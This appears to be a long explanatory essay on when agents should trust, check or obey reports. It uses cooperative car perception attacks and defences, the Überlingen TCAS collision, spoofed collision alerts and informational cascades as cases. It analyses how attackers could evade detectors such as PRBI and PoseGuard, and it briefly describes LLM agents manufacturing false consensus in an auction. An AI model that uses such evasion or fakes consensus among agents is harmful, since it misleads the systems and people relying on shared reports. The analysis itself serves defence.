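The LUCIA defence adds about a millisecond per frame. With it, the object under attack stayed in the detections in 86% to 95% of frames when the receiver's own sensors could see it, and in 38% to 72% when they couldn't, depending on the fusion system. Discounting the attacker's data can't bring back an object that no honest vehicle has seen. When the attacker disguised its data using a copy of the receiver's own feature map, the object stayed in the detections in 87% to 90% of frames with three of the fusion systems, but in only 56% with the fourth.

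### Comparing with the previous frame

CAD and ROBOSAC both take the receiver's own sensors as a sound reference, but an attacker can fool those too, for instance by firing laser pulses at the LiDAR. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, therefore trust no vehicle, including the receiver, and use the last accepted frame as the reference. Their method, PRBI (Pseudo-Random Bayesian Inference), measures how similar two successive lists of detected objects are:

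similarity = matched objects / all distinct objects in the two lists

In normal driving this was around 0.8, and under attack it rarely exceeded 0.3. PRBI treats any frame below 0.35 as a possible attack.

It then splits all the vehicles into two groups, fuses each group's data separately, and compares each result with the reference. This takes two extra checks however many vehicles there are. A group should pass only if it contains no attacker. If vehicles joined groups at random, each of k attackers would have an even chance of being in the other group, so a group would be clean with probability 1/2ᵏ. Solving for k gives an estimate of the number of attackers:

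k = log₂(1 / share of passed checks)

Suppose five vehicles, two of them attackers, have been through 12 frames of checks. Each vehicle shares its group's result in each frame, so there are 60 results. If 15 of them are passes, the share of passes is one quarter, and log₂ 4 = 2.

PRBI now puts the two vehicles with the worst records in one group and the other three in the second. If those two are the attackers, the other three pass, the share rises to 18/65, and the estimate drops to 1.85. PRBI rounds this down and isolates only one suspect in the next frame, which leaves the other attacker in the larger group, so nothing passes. After two such frames the share is 18/75 and the estimate is 2.06, so PRBI isolates both again. The estimate therefore hovers around the true number of attackers.

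Without this feedback, the formula would give only a rough estimate. An attacker's own results are never passes, so with purely random groups only 15% of the results (three fifths of a quarter) would be passes, and the estimate would be 2.7.

With five vehicles, PRBI needed 2.5 checks per frame on average, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC. It identified every attacker, even when four of the five vehicles were attackers, and typically took two to four frames. It recovered 79% to 87% of the accuracy lost to the attacks. When two of the five were attackers, it wrongly excluded about 6% of the honest vehicles.

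The estimate takes far longer to settle in larger groups. Yu and colleagues report about 100 frames for 15 vehicles and up to 500 for 20, which is about 10 seconds and up to 50 seconds at ten frames a second. Until the estimate settles, the receiver uses data only from vehicles that have passed the check at least once. PRBI also assumes that the first frame is clean.

A slow, small shift would almost certainly pass the similarity test, although Yu and colleagues did not try one. If a car two metres wide appears half a metre to one side, the old and new outlines still share 60% of their combined area. A matching rule that requires 50% would treat them as the same car, and PRBI would not start its group checks. The shifted position would then become part of the reference for the next frame.

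An attack that removed one pedestrian would also pass the check. If 20 objects were in view and one disappeared, the similarity would be 19/20, or 0.95. Starting from a perfect match, an attacker would have to remove 14 of the 20 to bring the similarity below 0.35. Yu and colleagues accept such misses because, they argue, an attack that leaves the similarity high has not significantly affected perception. That is reasonable for the attacks they tested, which did as much damage to the detections as possible, but wrong for an attack that removes only the pedestrian in the car's path.

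### Running estimates of trust

*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) combines evidence over many frames. Its system, the Multi-Agent Trust Estimator, separately estimates how far to trust each agent and each tracked object. Each estimate is a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1, like the earlier estimate of a sender's miss rate, but the system also allows for trust to change over time, since an attack can start at any moment.

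MATE infers trust by comparing what each agent reported with what it should have seen. It traces the LiDAR pulses to work out which areas the agent could see and which lay behind a truck or a building. An agent loses trust if it fails to report an object in full view, but not if its view was blocked. An object gains trust when trusted agents report it, and an agent gains trust when its reports agree with trusted objects. The fusion step then gives distrusted agents less weight and flags or drops distrusted objects.

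In simulated city traffic, MATE identified compromised agents with nearly 90% accuracy and removed 94% of the error that attacks added to the shared picture. It relies on a central computer that all the agents trust.

Each agent also supplies the estimate of its own field of view, so a compromised car that leaves out a pedestrian could avoid losing trust by claiming that it couldn't see the crossing. But this would defeat the purpose of leaving the pedestrian out, because a receiver has no reason to infer that the crossing is clear from a car that claims it couldn't see the crossing.

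### Half-metre shifts

All these defences are designed to detect fairly large errors. Zhang and colleagues tested five earlier defences and their own, PoseGuard, against half-metre shifts, with each alarm set to go off in 5% of clean cases. The table shows the share of attacks that each of four of these defences caught. MADE uses a neural network trained on clean data to measure how each sender changes the fused result.

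| Defence | Shifts of 0.5 to 2 m, simulated | Shifts up to 0.5 m, simulated | Shifts up to 0.5 m, real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 47–73% | 5–13% | 6–7% |
| LUCIA | 7–10% | 5–9% | 4% |
| MADE | 8–9% | 7–8% | 6% |
| PoseGuard | 96–99% | 58–84% | 49–53% |

ROBOSAC and MATE caught 5% or less of the false reports, no better than an alarm that went off at random in 5% of cases, so most of the earlier defences were close to useless here. CAD misses small shifts because the true and false positions mostly overlap. LUCIA misses them because it compares the whole feature map, and the attack changes only about 50 of the map's 140,000 cells.

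PoseGuard first picks out the objects that could affect the driving, which are those whose predicted paths come close to the car's own planned path. For each one, it compares the position in the fused data with the position according to the car's own sensors. If the two disagree, it compares the vehicles' features much as LUCIA does, but only in the area around that object. This takes less than 5 milliseconds. PoseGuard flagged the attack in all 22 closed-loop runs described earlier.

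The figures in the table cover only the last of these steps and assume that PoseGuard has already picked the right object. An attacker could also avoid detection more often by accepting a less reliable attack. PoseGuard mostly detects the unusual strength of the false features, which the attack makes up to three times as strong as normal to outweigh the honest data. When the simulated attack used features of normal strength, PoseGuard caught only 9% to 15% of the larger shifts, but the attack moved the vehicle to the intended place in only 42% to 68% of cases, compared with 75% to 94% for the full version.

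PoseGuard would be little help at the crossing. The approaching car's own sensors detect nothing behind the truck, so any report of a hidden pedestrian would conflict with their data, whether the report was true or false. And if the attacker has removed the pedestrian from the report, she isn't among the detected objects that PoseGuard starts from.

### Five per cent at ten frames a second

A false alarm rate of 5% sounds low, but the car repeats the check with every frame. If it checks one object ten times a second, it can expect

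0.05 × 10 = 0.5 false alarms per second

or 900 in a half-hour drive. PoseGuard's first two steps would reduce this by skipping most objects. If only one frame in twenty needed the final comparison, there would be a false alarm about every 40 seconds.

If attacks are rare, most alarms are false. Suppose an attacker is at work in one frame in 100,000, and the check catches 80% of attacks but also raises an alarm in 5% of frames without one. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05, or 16, so the probability of an attack after an alarm is only about 1 in 6,250. A car could respond to every alarm by ignoring its partners' data about an object it can see for itself, but it couldn't brake each time.

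If errors in successive frames were independent, waiting for three alarms in a row would cut the false alarm rate to 0.05³, or one frame in 8,000, which is about one every 13 minutes. But the check would catch only 0.8³, or 51%, of attacks within their first three frames, and in the tests on recordings the whole attack lasted three frames. The two extra frames would also take 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. The check would probably also repeat its errors from frame to frame, as detectors do, so false alarms would come in runs and the rule would filter out fewer of them.

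### Too few witnesses

Honest vehicles can outvote a dishonest one only if there are enough of them. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved a limit of this kind in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). Their participants exchange messages to agree on a plan, but faulty ones may send different messages to different recipients. If the messages are unsigned, the participants can be sure of agreeing only if more than two thirds of them work correctly, so tolerating f faulty participants takes at least 3f + 1 in total.

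If car A tells car B that the crossing is clear, and car C tells B that A reported a pedestrian, B can't tell whether A sent two different reports or C is lying about the one it received. Zhang and colleagues point out in their work on CAD that an attacker on the road can likewise send false data to the victim alone, so a majority vote among the other cars won't expose it.

Digital signatures remove the two-thirds limit, because C can forward A's signed report to B, who can see that it contradicts the one A sent B. Vehicle messages already carry signatures. But the theorem guarantees only that the honest cars agree, so if A signs a false "clear" and sends it to everyone, they will all agree on something false. Hallyburton and Pajic add that methods based on this theory assume perfect perception, but real sensors make mistakes even when nobody is lying.

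A receiver that decides by majority vote whether a pedestrian is there needs 2f + 1 witnesses to outvote f liars, or three witnesses if one is lying. Only vehicles that can see the spot qualify as witnesses. CAD needs only one honest witness to reveal a conflict, but if one car reports free ground and another reports an obstacle, the conflict alone doesn't show which is right.

Occlusion often leaves an object with fewer than three witnesses. In the motorway simulation, where half the vehicles shared data, each object had an average of 3.4 witnesses. If the number of witnesses followed a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, about 34% of objects would have fewer than three. If one vehicle in twenty shared data, more than 99% would. The true shares may well be higher, because one truck can block the view of several cars at once.

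PRBI worked with four attackers among five vehicles because it doesn't need an honest majority. But it needs an honest frame from before the false reports began. If the watching car has reported "clear" ever since the approaching car came into range, the previous frame contains the same false report.

At the crossing, only the watching car can see past the truck, so none of these comparisons can expose a false "clear" before the approaching car can see for itself. A sensor on a lamp post would provide a second report. If it reported a pedestrian while the watching car reported "clear", the approaching car couldn't tell which was wrong, but it should still brake. If both had the honest detector's error rates, the probability of a pedestrian would be about 11%, far above the 1% at which the car should brake.

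## When should an agent check a report before acting on it?

A second sensor, such as the one on the lamp post, helps only if its reading arrives while the car can still act on it. An agent should keep checking as long as the expected gain from a better decision exceeds the loss from the delay. The gain is the expected loss from the best action now, minus the expected loss if the agent chooses after seeing the result.

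Suppose again that 10% of senders always say "clear". After hearing "clear", the approaching car puts the probability of a pedestrian at 0.77%, so it should drive on, with an expected loss of 0.77. It could instead wait for the lamp-post sensor and brake only if that sensor detects someone. If the sensor has the honest detector's error rates and makes its errors independently, the expected loss falls to

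0.0077 × 0.05 × 100 + 0.9923 × 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.06

The check is therefore worth about 0.71, where 1 is the loss from a needless brake. If the lamp-post sensor also reports "clear", a further independent sensor would be worth about 0.02. A car that loses 0.05 by waiting for each reading should wait for the lamp-post sensor but not for a further one if the lamp-post sensor reports "clear".

A check that can't change the action is worth nothing. If an honest detector reports "present" and the lamp post then reports "clear", the probability of a pedestrian would still be 11%, so the car would brake either way. But two independent "clear" readings would lower it to 0.65%, below the braking threshold. A plan to consult two such sensors is worth about 0.10 before counting the delay, even though the first reading alone is worth nothing. A receiver that looks only one check ahead can stop checking too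 early.

### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, a rule for when to stop collecting evidence. The receiver starts with a ratio of 1 and multiplies it by the likelihood ratio of each new observation. It accepts the claim when the ratio reaches an upper limit, rejects it at a lower limit, and otherwise takes another observation.

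Suppose the approaching car can see a sliver of the crossing past the truck and compares each of its camera frames with the report. A frame agrees with a true report 90% of the time and with a false one 30% of the time. Each agreement multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.9/0.3, or 3, and each disagreement multiplies it by 0.1/0.7, or 1/7. If the car is allowed to reject 1% of true reports and accept 1% of false ones, Wald's limits on the ratio are 0.99/0.01 = 99 and 1/99.

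On a logarithmic scale the multiplications become additions, so the average number of frames is the distance to the limit divided by the average step. For a true report the average step is

0.9 × ln 3 − 0.1 × ln 7 ≈ 0.79

The distance is ln 99, or 4.6, reduced slightly to 4.5 because the test occasionally ends at the wrong limit. Dividing gives about 5.7 frames, or 0.57 seconds at ten frames a second. A car at 50 km/h travels 8 metres in that time. Rejecting a false report takes about 4.4 frames.

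Wald's formula assumes that the ratio stops exactly on the limit, but it usually overshoots, because four agreements give 81 and five give 243. The actual average for a true report is about 6.5 frames, compared with the 12 needed for the same error rates if the number of frames is fixed in advance.

The chosen 1% error rates may be stricter than the car needs. If the car ignored the report and started from its prior of 5%, two agreeing frames would lower the probability of a pedestrian to about 0.6%, which is already low enough for it to keep driving.

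All these figures assume independent frames, but detectors tend to repeat their errors. If the camera's errors last three frames at a time, only every third frame adds new evidence. The test then needs 17 frames instead of 5.7, and the car travels 24 metres in that time. The worst case is a smear on the lens that makes every frame repeat the first. Five agreeing frames then seem to give odds of 243 to 1 but really give only 3 to 1, and the test accepts 30% of false reports instead of 1%.

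### What a deadline does to the test

Wald's test has no time limit, but thirty metres from the crossing the car can take in only about eleven more frames and still stop. If the frames are independent, the test will by then have confirmed 94% of true reports and wrongly rejected fewer than 1%, leaving about 5% undecided. In those cases the car has to act on the probability it has reached, braking if it is above 1/101.

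The limits should therefore move closer together as the deadline approaches, because the car has less evidence left to wait for. They meet at the braking threshold at the last point where the car can stop. The car should use every frame until then unless waiting does some harm, for instance because late braking has to be harder and may surprise the driver behind.

### Slowing down to buy time

A fallback action is acceptable whether the report is true or false. Suppose the car starts braking gently 30 metres out, at 3 metres per second squared, until it reaches 30 km/h. It can then collect about 23 frames before it has to commit, compared with 11 at full speed. That is enough even for the test that needs 17 frames because the camera repeats its errors. The car loses about a second and a half by the time it is back at 50 km/h.

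Slowing down at one crossing matters little, but the delay and risk add up if alarms are frequent. At one false alarm every 40 seconds, the rate estimated earlier for a filtered check on shared perception, the car would slow down 45 times in half an hour. It would lose only about a minute in total, but each time the driver behind might react too late.

Fallback actions are also easy to exploit. The turning car benefits when the other car slows. If the receiver slows whenever it is in doubt, the sender only needs a report that is hard to dismiss, even if the receiver doesn't believe it. An attacker can delay traffic on a whole street in the same way by sending a stream of implausible reports, since each one takes almost no effort to send.

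One defence is to base the fallback on what the car itself can see. A car that slows at every crossing where something blocks its view loses a second and a half each time, but no sender can make it slow more often. The car then uses messages only to decide what to do after slowing.

### Rules that forbid checking

Slowing works at the crossing because it is safe whatever the watching car does. Some situations have no such action. If two cars meet head-on in a narrow lane, each has to swerve, and they will miss each other only if both steer to their own right or both to their own left. The best direction for each car depends on which way the other is steering at that moment.

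Suppose the rule is "steer right" and an oncoming driver follows it with probability c. Steering right leads to a collision with probability 1 − c and steering left with probability c, so following the rule is better whenever c is above one half. Further checking helps only if it reveals what the other driver is about to do, and hesitating makes a driver harder to predict.

Airliners use a rule of this kind. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates the time until they are closest. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, above 20,000 feet TCAS warns the crew of traffic when that time falls to 48 seconds. At 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". If both aircraft have TCAS, their units coordinate so that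 one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

### The Überlingen collision

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels were both at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. Both had working TCAS units. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute before the planes collided in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

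| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to increase its descent |
| 20 | The controller gives the Tupolev crew the wrong position for the Boeing |
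| 13 | The Boeing crew report a "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to increase its climb |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 69 people on the Tupolev and both pilots of the Boeing died.

The controller was alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. He was working at two screens and trying to guide a late Airbus to another airport. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict warning and his telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger called three times but could not get through. He noticed the conflict late, told the Tupolev to descend, and turned back to the Airbus. He did not know about the TCAS advisories and did not hear the Boeing's report.

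In the Tupolev, a copilot with no assigned duties on that flight pointed out that TCAS said "climb". The captain answered, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller, and the crew kept descending. The BFU thinks the controller's second call confirmed the decision in the crew's minds. But it was hardly independent evidence, because the same person was repeating the same instruction. It also gave them no information about what the Boeing was doing. Descending was safe for the Tupolev only if the Boeing did not descend, and the Boeing's pilots had trained to obey TCAS.

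The Boeing's captain switched off the autopilot within about two seconds of the advisory and was descending at the required rate after twelve seconds. The investigators concluded that his crew had reacted correctly. But descending put them in the path of the other aircraft, whose crew had not followed its advisory.

### The case for immediate compliance

The BFU argued that a crew must follow an advisory at once and tell the controller afterwards. TCAS issues an advisory only when other protections, such as the controller's instructions, have failed or are not working well enough. Asking the controller or consulting other instruments could use up the time that remains. TCAS also coordinates the advisories it gives the two aircraft, so the system makes sense only if crews everywhere rely on it.

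The investigators also argued that a pilot has no better basis for a decision than TCAS. The Tupolev crew had seen the Boeing, but at night and at high altitude a pilot can hardly judge another aircraft's distance or relative height. The two aircraft were closing at about 365 metres per second, and neither crew could have recognised how near the other was until the last few seconds. Looking out of the window therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1, in the terms used for the crossing.

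The written rules were less clear than this argument. International procedures let pilots use their "best judgement", and the manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection, but it also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. The BFU assumes that the crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. So the collision is weak evidence against fixed rules in general, but stronger evidence against giving pilots conflicting rules for the same situation.

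Three months after the accident, the investigators recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) require pilots to follow advisories. Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004) also lists a later recommendation that aircraft transmit their advisories to controllers. A controller who could see the advisory would have less reason to contradict it.

### When one crew does not comply

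Both aircraft carried TCAS version 7, which could reverse its advisories during an encounter. If it had done so at Überlingen, the Tupolev could have kept descending while the Boeing climbed. But a reversal required, among other things, a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction, and the two aircraft were descending at almost the same height. The designers set such conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made crews trust the system less.

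*Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic* (Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, 2006) describes a deeper flaw. Each unit predicted its own aircraft's path as if its crew would obey, and kept the original advisory as long as that path looked safe. The Tupolev's unit therefore kept calculating as if the aircraft were about to climb.

The revised software compares the aircraft's actual vertical speed with the advisory. If the crew are not complying, it predicts the path from the observed speed instead, which makes a reversal more likely. It also relaxes the condition on height difference. The table shows near-collisions with TCAS as a share of those without it, in simulated encounters between two equipped aircraft. A near-collision here means passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

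| Model of air traffic | Both crews comply | One complies, version 7 | One complies, revised software |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3% | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| Europe | 2.0% | 23.1% | 20.2% |
| ICAO standard | 1.0% | 42.2% | 32.0% |

Even if the other crew ignores its advisory, a crew is much safer with TCAS than without it. But whether the other crew complies affects safety far more than which version of the software is installed. The revised software cut near-collisions by 46% in encounters like the one at Überlingen, its best result. At the lowest altitudes the reduction was only 24%, because advisories there come 15 to 20 seconds before the closest approach, which leaves the software little time to detect that a crew is not complying.

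The change went into version 7.1. *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (Chludzinski, 2009) tested that version on about 8.4 million simulated encounters, many of them designed to make TCAS fail. When both aircraft had TCAS, the new version was safer than version 7 if one crew ignored its advisory, but slightly less safe if both crews complied. In the first case, it prevented 648 near-collisions that version 7 had allowed and caused 40 new ones. In the second, it prevented none and caused 23, mostly in encounters with an unusually fast climb or descent.

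That trade-off is worthwhile only if pilots disobey often enough. Zeitlin and colleagues put the break-even point at about 99% compliance, and real crews complied far less often. In recordings from the airspace around Boston, most pilots did not respond both promptly and correctly, and a fairly high share moved in the wrong direction. The researchers estimated that the flaw in version 7 would cause one mid-air collision in Europe every four years. They based that estimate on two observed events, and their range for how often such events occur would allow anything from one collision a year to one every 30 years.

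The revised system lets the crew start to climb or descend at once, and monitors the manoeuvre as it happens to check whether they are using its reports.

### The false alerts near Washington

On 1 March 2025, crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received collision alerts about aircraft that weren't there, and pilots manoeuvred to avoid them. One crew, at about 1,200 feet, said that something was "diving straight onto us", according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025). Two members of the U.S. House of Representatives reported ten false resolution advisories and three abandoned landings in the first week of March in a letter (2025). A collision near the same airport had killed 67 people only weeks earlier, so the crews had good reason to take the alerts seriously.

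Officials disagreed about the cause. Senator Ted Cruz blamed anti-drone tests that he said the Secret Service and the Navy had run on a frequency similar to the one TCAS uses, despite an FAA warning (Funk, *Secret Service anti-drone test accidentally sent D.C. flights urgent cockpit alerts*, 2025). When Cruz asked whether this account was accurate, the acting head of the FAA replied, "Yes, sir, that is correct," according to FlightGlobal. The Secret Service told FLYING that it had not tested any drone system in the Washington area that day, and the Navy did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

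According to the more specific letter sent by the U.S. House of Representatives in April, the FAA analysed the radio spectrum and traced the alerts to a Secret Service system at a nearby military site. The FAA said that the Secret Service had run the system outside the agreed limits and without notice. House members also ask in the letter whether the Secret Service was testing the system or responding to a possible drone. If it was responding to a drone, its denial of testing could be literally true. *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025* (Shepardson, 2026) still attributed the alerts to testing by both the Secret Service and the Navy, citing the FAA and Cruz. The FAA's analysis makes interference from the Secret Service's equipment the most likely explanation, but the Navy's part is less clear.

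Obeying was still right for a single crew. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a needless manoeuvre, a crew should obey even if only one advisory in a thousand is genuine. But the manoeuvre itself can be dangerous close to the ground and in a crowded sky, so TCAS has built-in limits. According to the Tupolev's manual, for example, TCAS gives no instruction to increase a descent below 1,450 feet, and none to climb or descend below 900 feet while the aircraft is descending. A ground-proximity warning also takes priority over TCAS. The designers worked out these exceptions in advance so that crews don't have to do so in flight.

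False advisories probably do most of their harm later, if they teach crews to hesitate. In simulations that Zeitlin and colleagues report, slow crews waited nine seconds instead of five and then climbed or descended at no more than 500 feet per minute. When both crews were slow, TCAS itself caused about 100 times as many near-collisions as when both responded promptly. Crews can also turn advisories off. *Safety vs. Security* (2019) explains that TCAS has a setting that gives only traffic warnings.

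Obeying without checking is riskier still if someone triggers the alerts on purpose. *Safety vs. Security* describes how an attacker could transmit replies from a fake aircraft that seems to gradually approach a real one. TCAS can't verify who sent the replies. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) reports simulations using the code of ACAS X, a newer collision-avoidance system, in which false signals triggered needless advisories in about 44% of encounters. Between 2,350 and 13,300 feet above the ground, the rate was nearly 79%.

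In the seconds available, a crew can't check whether an alert is false, so other people have to guard against false alerts at other times. Engineers can make the signals harder to forge, regulators can keep other transmitters off the frequency, and investigators can trace false alerts in an audit. The crew can ask questions after they have complied. Later that March, a Delta crew who had responded to an advisory near the same airport asked the controller whether there had really been an aircraft about 500 feet below them. There had been, as Air Force jets were passing on their way to a flyby.

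### When to check, slow down or obey

Checking is best when an independent source can provide a result before the last safe moment to act and at least one possible result would change the agent's action. Waiting for more messages from the same sender, or for more frames from a camera that repeats its errors, uses up distance and adds little new information.

If checking a report may take too long, a fallback action is better, provided it is safe whatever the other agent does and leaves other options open. Slowing at a blind crossing is one example. The crews in the Überlingen mid-air collision had no such fallback, because two aircraft on converging paths at the same height will collide if both wait. A fallback is also a poor choice when the sender benefits from triggering it, unless the receiver relies on its own observations to decide when to use it.

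A fixed rule is worth having when the agents' actions must fit together, there is no time for a useful check, and each agent can expect the other to obey. It has to be the only rule that applies at that moment, its exceptions have to be settled beforehand, and its signals have to be hard for outsiders to forge. A system that detects when one side isn't complying also helps.

Cars that share perception are far from meeting these conditions. Any insider can send a validly signed "clear", and cars from different manufacturers may not respond to it in the same way. An insider could cause a collision if cars were required to drive on after an unchecked "clear", but usually only a delay if they were required to slow after an unchecked "present".

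## How does one false report spread through a joint plan?

A car that receives a false report may pass it on, and other cars may act on what that car does, so one false report can affect agents that never heard from the original sender. It spreads when a receiver counts several copies of the same claim as separate evidence, when agents copy what others do without knowing why they did it, and when one agent's plan is safe only if another's message is true.

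### Repetition: one report counted three times

Suppose the watching car reports a pedestrian and the report has a likelihood ratio of 8, about what it was worth when a tenth of senders always said "present". An approaching car with a prior of 5% should then have odds of

(1/19) × 8 = 8/19, or a probability of about 30%

Now two other cars receive the report and pass it on in their own names. If the approaching car treats the three messages as independent, it multiplies the odds by 8 three times and gets 512 to 19, a probability of about 96%. Nobody has checked the crossing again, so the probability should still be 30%.

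That mistake does little harm here, because the car should brake at either figure. A repeated "clear" is more dangerous. Suppose the approaching car's camera detects movement, and the car puts the probability of a pedestrian at 50%. If a tenth of senders always report "clear", one "clear" report should lower the probability to 13%, and the car should still brake. If the car counts that report three times, the probability falls to 0.3%, and the car drives on despite the movement its camera detected.

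Relaying probabilities makes the repetition hard to spot. A car that raised its estimate from 5% to 30% after hearing the report may broadcast "30%". A receiver that removes the 5% prior, as it should for an independent witness, recovers the report's likelihood ratio of 8 but can't tell whether the relaying car saw anything itself. Two cars can raise each other's estimates from 30% to 77% to 96% by passing the same report back and forth.

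An attacker can produce the repetition on purpose. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this manufactured consensus. In its example, a seller controls a group of agents that bid and comment in an online auction, and a buyer infers from the apparent demand that the item is valuable. The repetition can also arise by accident, if a system stores an early error in memory and later retrieves it as apparent confirmation.

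The most direct remedy is a source record, in which each message carries an identifier for the original observation and the receiver counts each identifier once. This works best if relays forward the original signed message, so that they can't alter it. But an attacker with several credentials can send one lie under several identifiers, and if two uncompromised cameras misread the same shadow, the receiver will count their mistake twice. Li and colleagues propose that language-model agents keep similar records of what evidence changed each belief, and that a filter check each change before it reaches memory or other agents. They list false alarms and scale among the difficulties.

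Agents should also send evidence instead of conclusions. Suppose a relaying car has its own evidence, with a ratio of 2. If it forwards the original report along with its own ratio, the receiver multiplies by 16 and reaches 46%. If it sends only its conclusion, the receiver infers a ratio of 16, multiplies it by the 8 it had already heard from the watching car, and reaches 87% because it has counted the watching car's report twice.

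Sometimes nobody has kept the records. For numerical estimates such as positions, Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a method in 1997 called covariance intersection. If two estimates have independent errors, their precisions (one divided by the variance) add up, so two estimates that are each typically 1 metre off combine into one that is 0.71 metres off. If the second is a copy of the first, the real error is still 1 metre and the receiver has become overconfident. Covariance intersection instead gives the precisions weights that add up to one:

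1/P = w/A + (1 − w)/B

Here A and B are the variances of the two estimates, P is the variance of the combined estimate, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Combining two copies of an estimate with a variance of 1 gives P = 1 for any w. If neither estimate understates its own error, the combined one won't either, however closely the two errors are related.

With this method, the receiver gains less from witnesses who really are independent. Suppose one car locates the pedestrian to within 0.5 metres along the road and 2 metres across it, and another does the reverse. With equal weights, the combined error is 0.69 metres in each direction, compared with 0.49 if the receiver could safely assume independence. The logarithmic pool described earlier has the same drawback for probabilities. With a weight of one third each, three reports with a ratio of 8 count as one, which is correct if they are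 copies but understates the evidence if the witnesses are independent. Neither method detects a lie, and a false position reported with a falsely small error gets a large weight.

### Imitation: how a queue of agents copies one mistake

Agents can spread an error without sending any messages. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an informational cascade as a situation in which it is best to copy those who acted earlier, regardless of one's own information.

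For example, suppose cars reach a fork one at a time in fog. Only one road is open, and each is equally likely to be the open one. Each car's sensor correctly identifies the open road 70% of the time. A car can see which way all earlier cars went but not what their sensors detected.

The first car follows its sensor. If the second car's sensor agrees with the first car's choice, it goes the same way. If not, the evidence balances and it picks a road at random. Suppose both have gone left and the third car's sensor points right. The first car's choice has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, in favour of left. The second car would have followed with probability 0.85 if left was right and 0.65 if it was wrong, which adds a ratio of 1.31. Together these give 3.05. The third car's own sensor reduces that to 1.31, or a 57% chance that the left road is open, so it should go left.

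The third car would have gone left whatever its sensor detected, so the fourth car learns nothing from the third car's choice. The fourth car therefore makes the same calculation and also goes left, and so does every car after it.

The first two cars both take the right road with probability 0.7 × 0.85, or 0.595, and both take the wrong one with probability 0.3 × 0.65, or 0.195. Otherwise they split, their choices cancel out, and the third car starts afresh. The share of cascades that settle on the wrong road is therefore

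0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) = 24.7%

A thousand cars do no better than this, because only the first few sensors influence any car's decision. If just eleven cars pooled their sensor readings and followed the majority, they would be wrong about 8% of the time. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), describes a cascade as a complete blockage of learning.

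If the first car deliberately takes the wrong road, the chance of a wrong cascade rises from 25% to 74%. The second car follows it with probability 0.65, and otherwise the third car decides as if it were first. Cars can reduce the risk by following their own sensors when the evidence balances, instead of picking at random. The second car's choice then always shows what it detected, and the chance of a wrong cascade falls to 16% if all the cars are honest and 41% if the first is dishonest.

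The order in which agents act matters too. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the best-informed agent goes first, everyone copies it and the group acts on a single observation. If the first agent is slightly less accurate than the rest, everyone from the third agent on does better, because the second uses its own information. A well-informed agent who acts later can break a cascade.

Cascades also break easily, because even a long series of matching decisions rests on little evidence. In a calculation with sensors that are right 75% of the time, 81% of cascades are correct. That rises to 86% if an average of one extra reading per thousand agents becomes public, and to 98% with ten. Sharing sensor readings instead of decisions helps more, because a run of contrary readings can then change what the group does.

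The model fits traffic only partly. It assumes that the same choice is best for everyone, but a car ahead may have turned left because its owner lives there. It also assumes that agents choose among a few options. When they can choose anywhere on a continuous scale, their actions reveal more and behaviour generally converges on the right answer, so a following car may learn more from how much the car ahead slows than from whether it stops.

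### Dependence: when the message makes the plan safe

Cars in a platoon, a line of vehicles that coordinate by radio, can drive closer together than they safely could by sight. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), cars half a second apart have a gap of 10 metres. If the car in front brakes and the follower then brakes just as hard, by the time both stop the gap will have shrunk by the distance the follower travelled before reacting. With a truthful braking message, the follower can react in 0.1 seconds, after travelling 2 metres. If it relied on sight and took 1 second to react, it would travel 20 metres, twice the gap. With both cars braking at 7 metres per second squared, it would hit the car in front at a relative speed of about 25 km/h.

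The follower can't keep this gap and also take time to decide whether to believe the message. It has to brake at once, so a false braking message will make it brake too. If every car behind receives the same message, they all slow together and little harm results. But a human driver 10 metres behind the last of them, with no radio and a one-second reaction time, faces the collision calculated above.

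A message that hides braking is worse. Suppose the car in front brakes hard but reports that it is accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, and the follower matches the report for one second before its own radar data override it. The follower is then 5.5 metres behind and moving 9 metres per second faster, and even with full braking it collides at 32 km/h. One of the simulated attacks described earlier ended in a crash of this kind.

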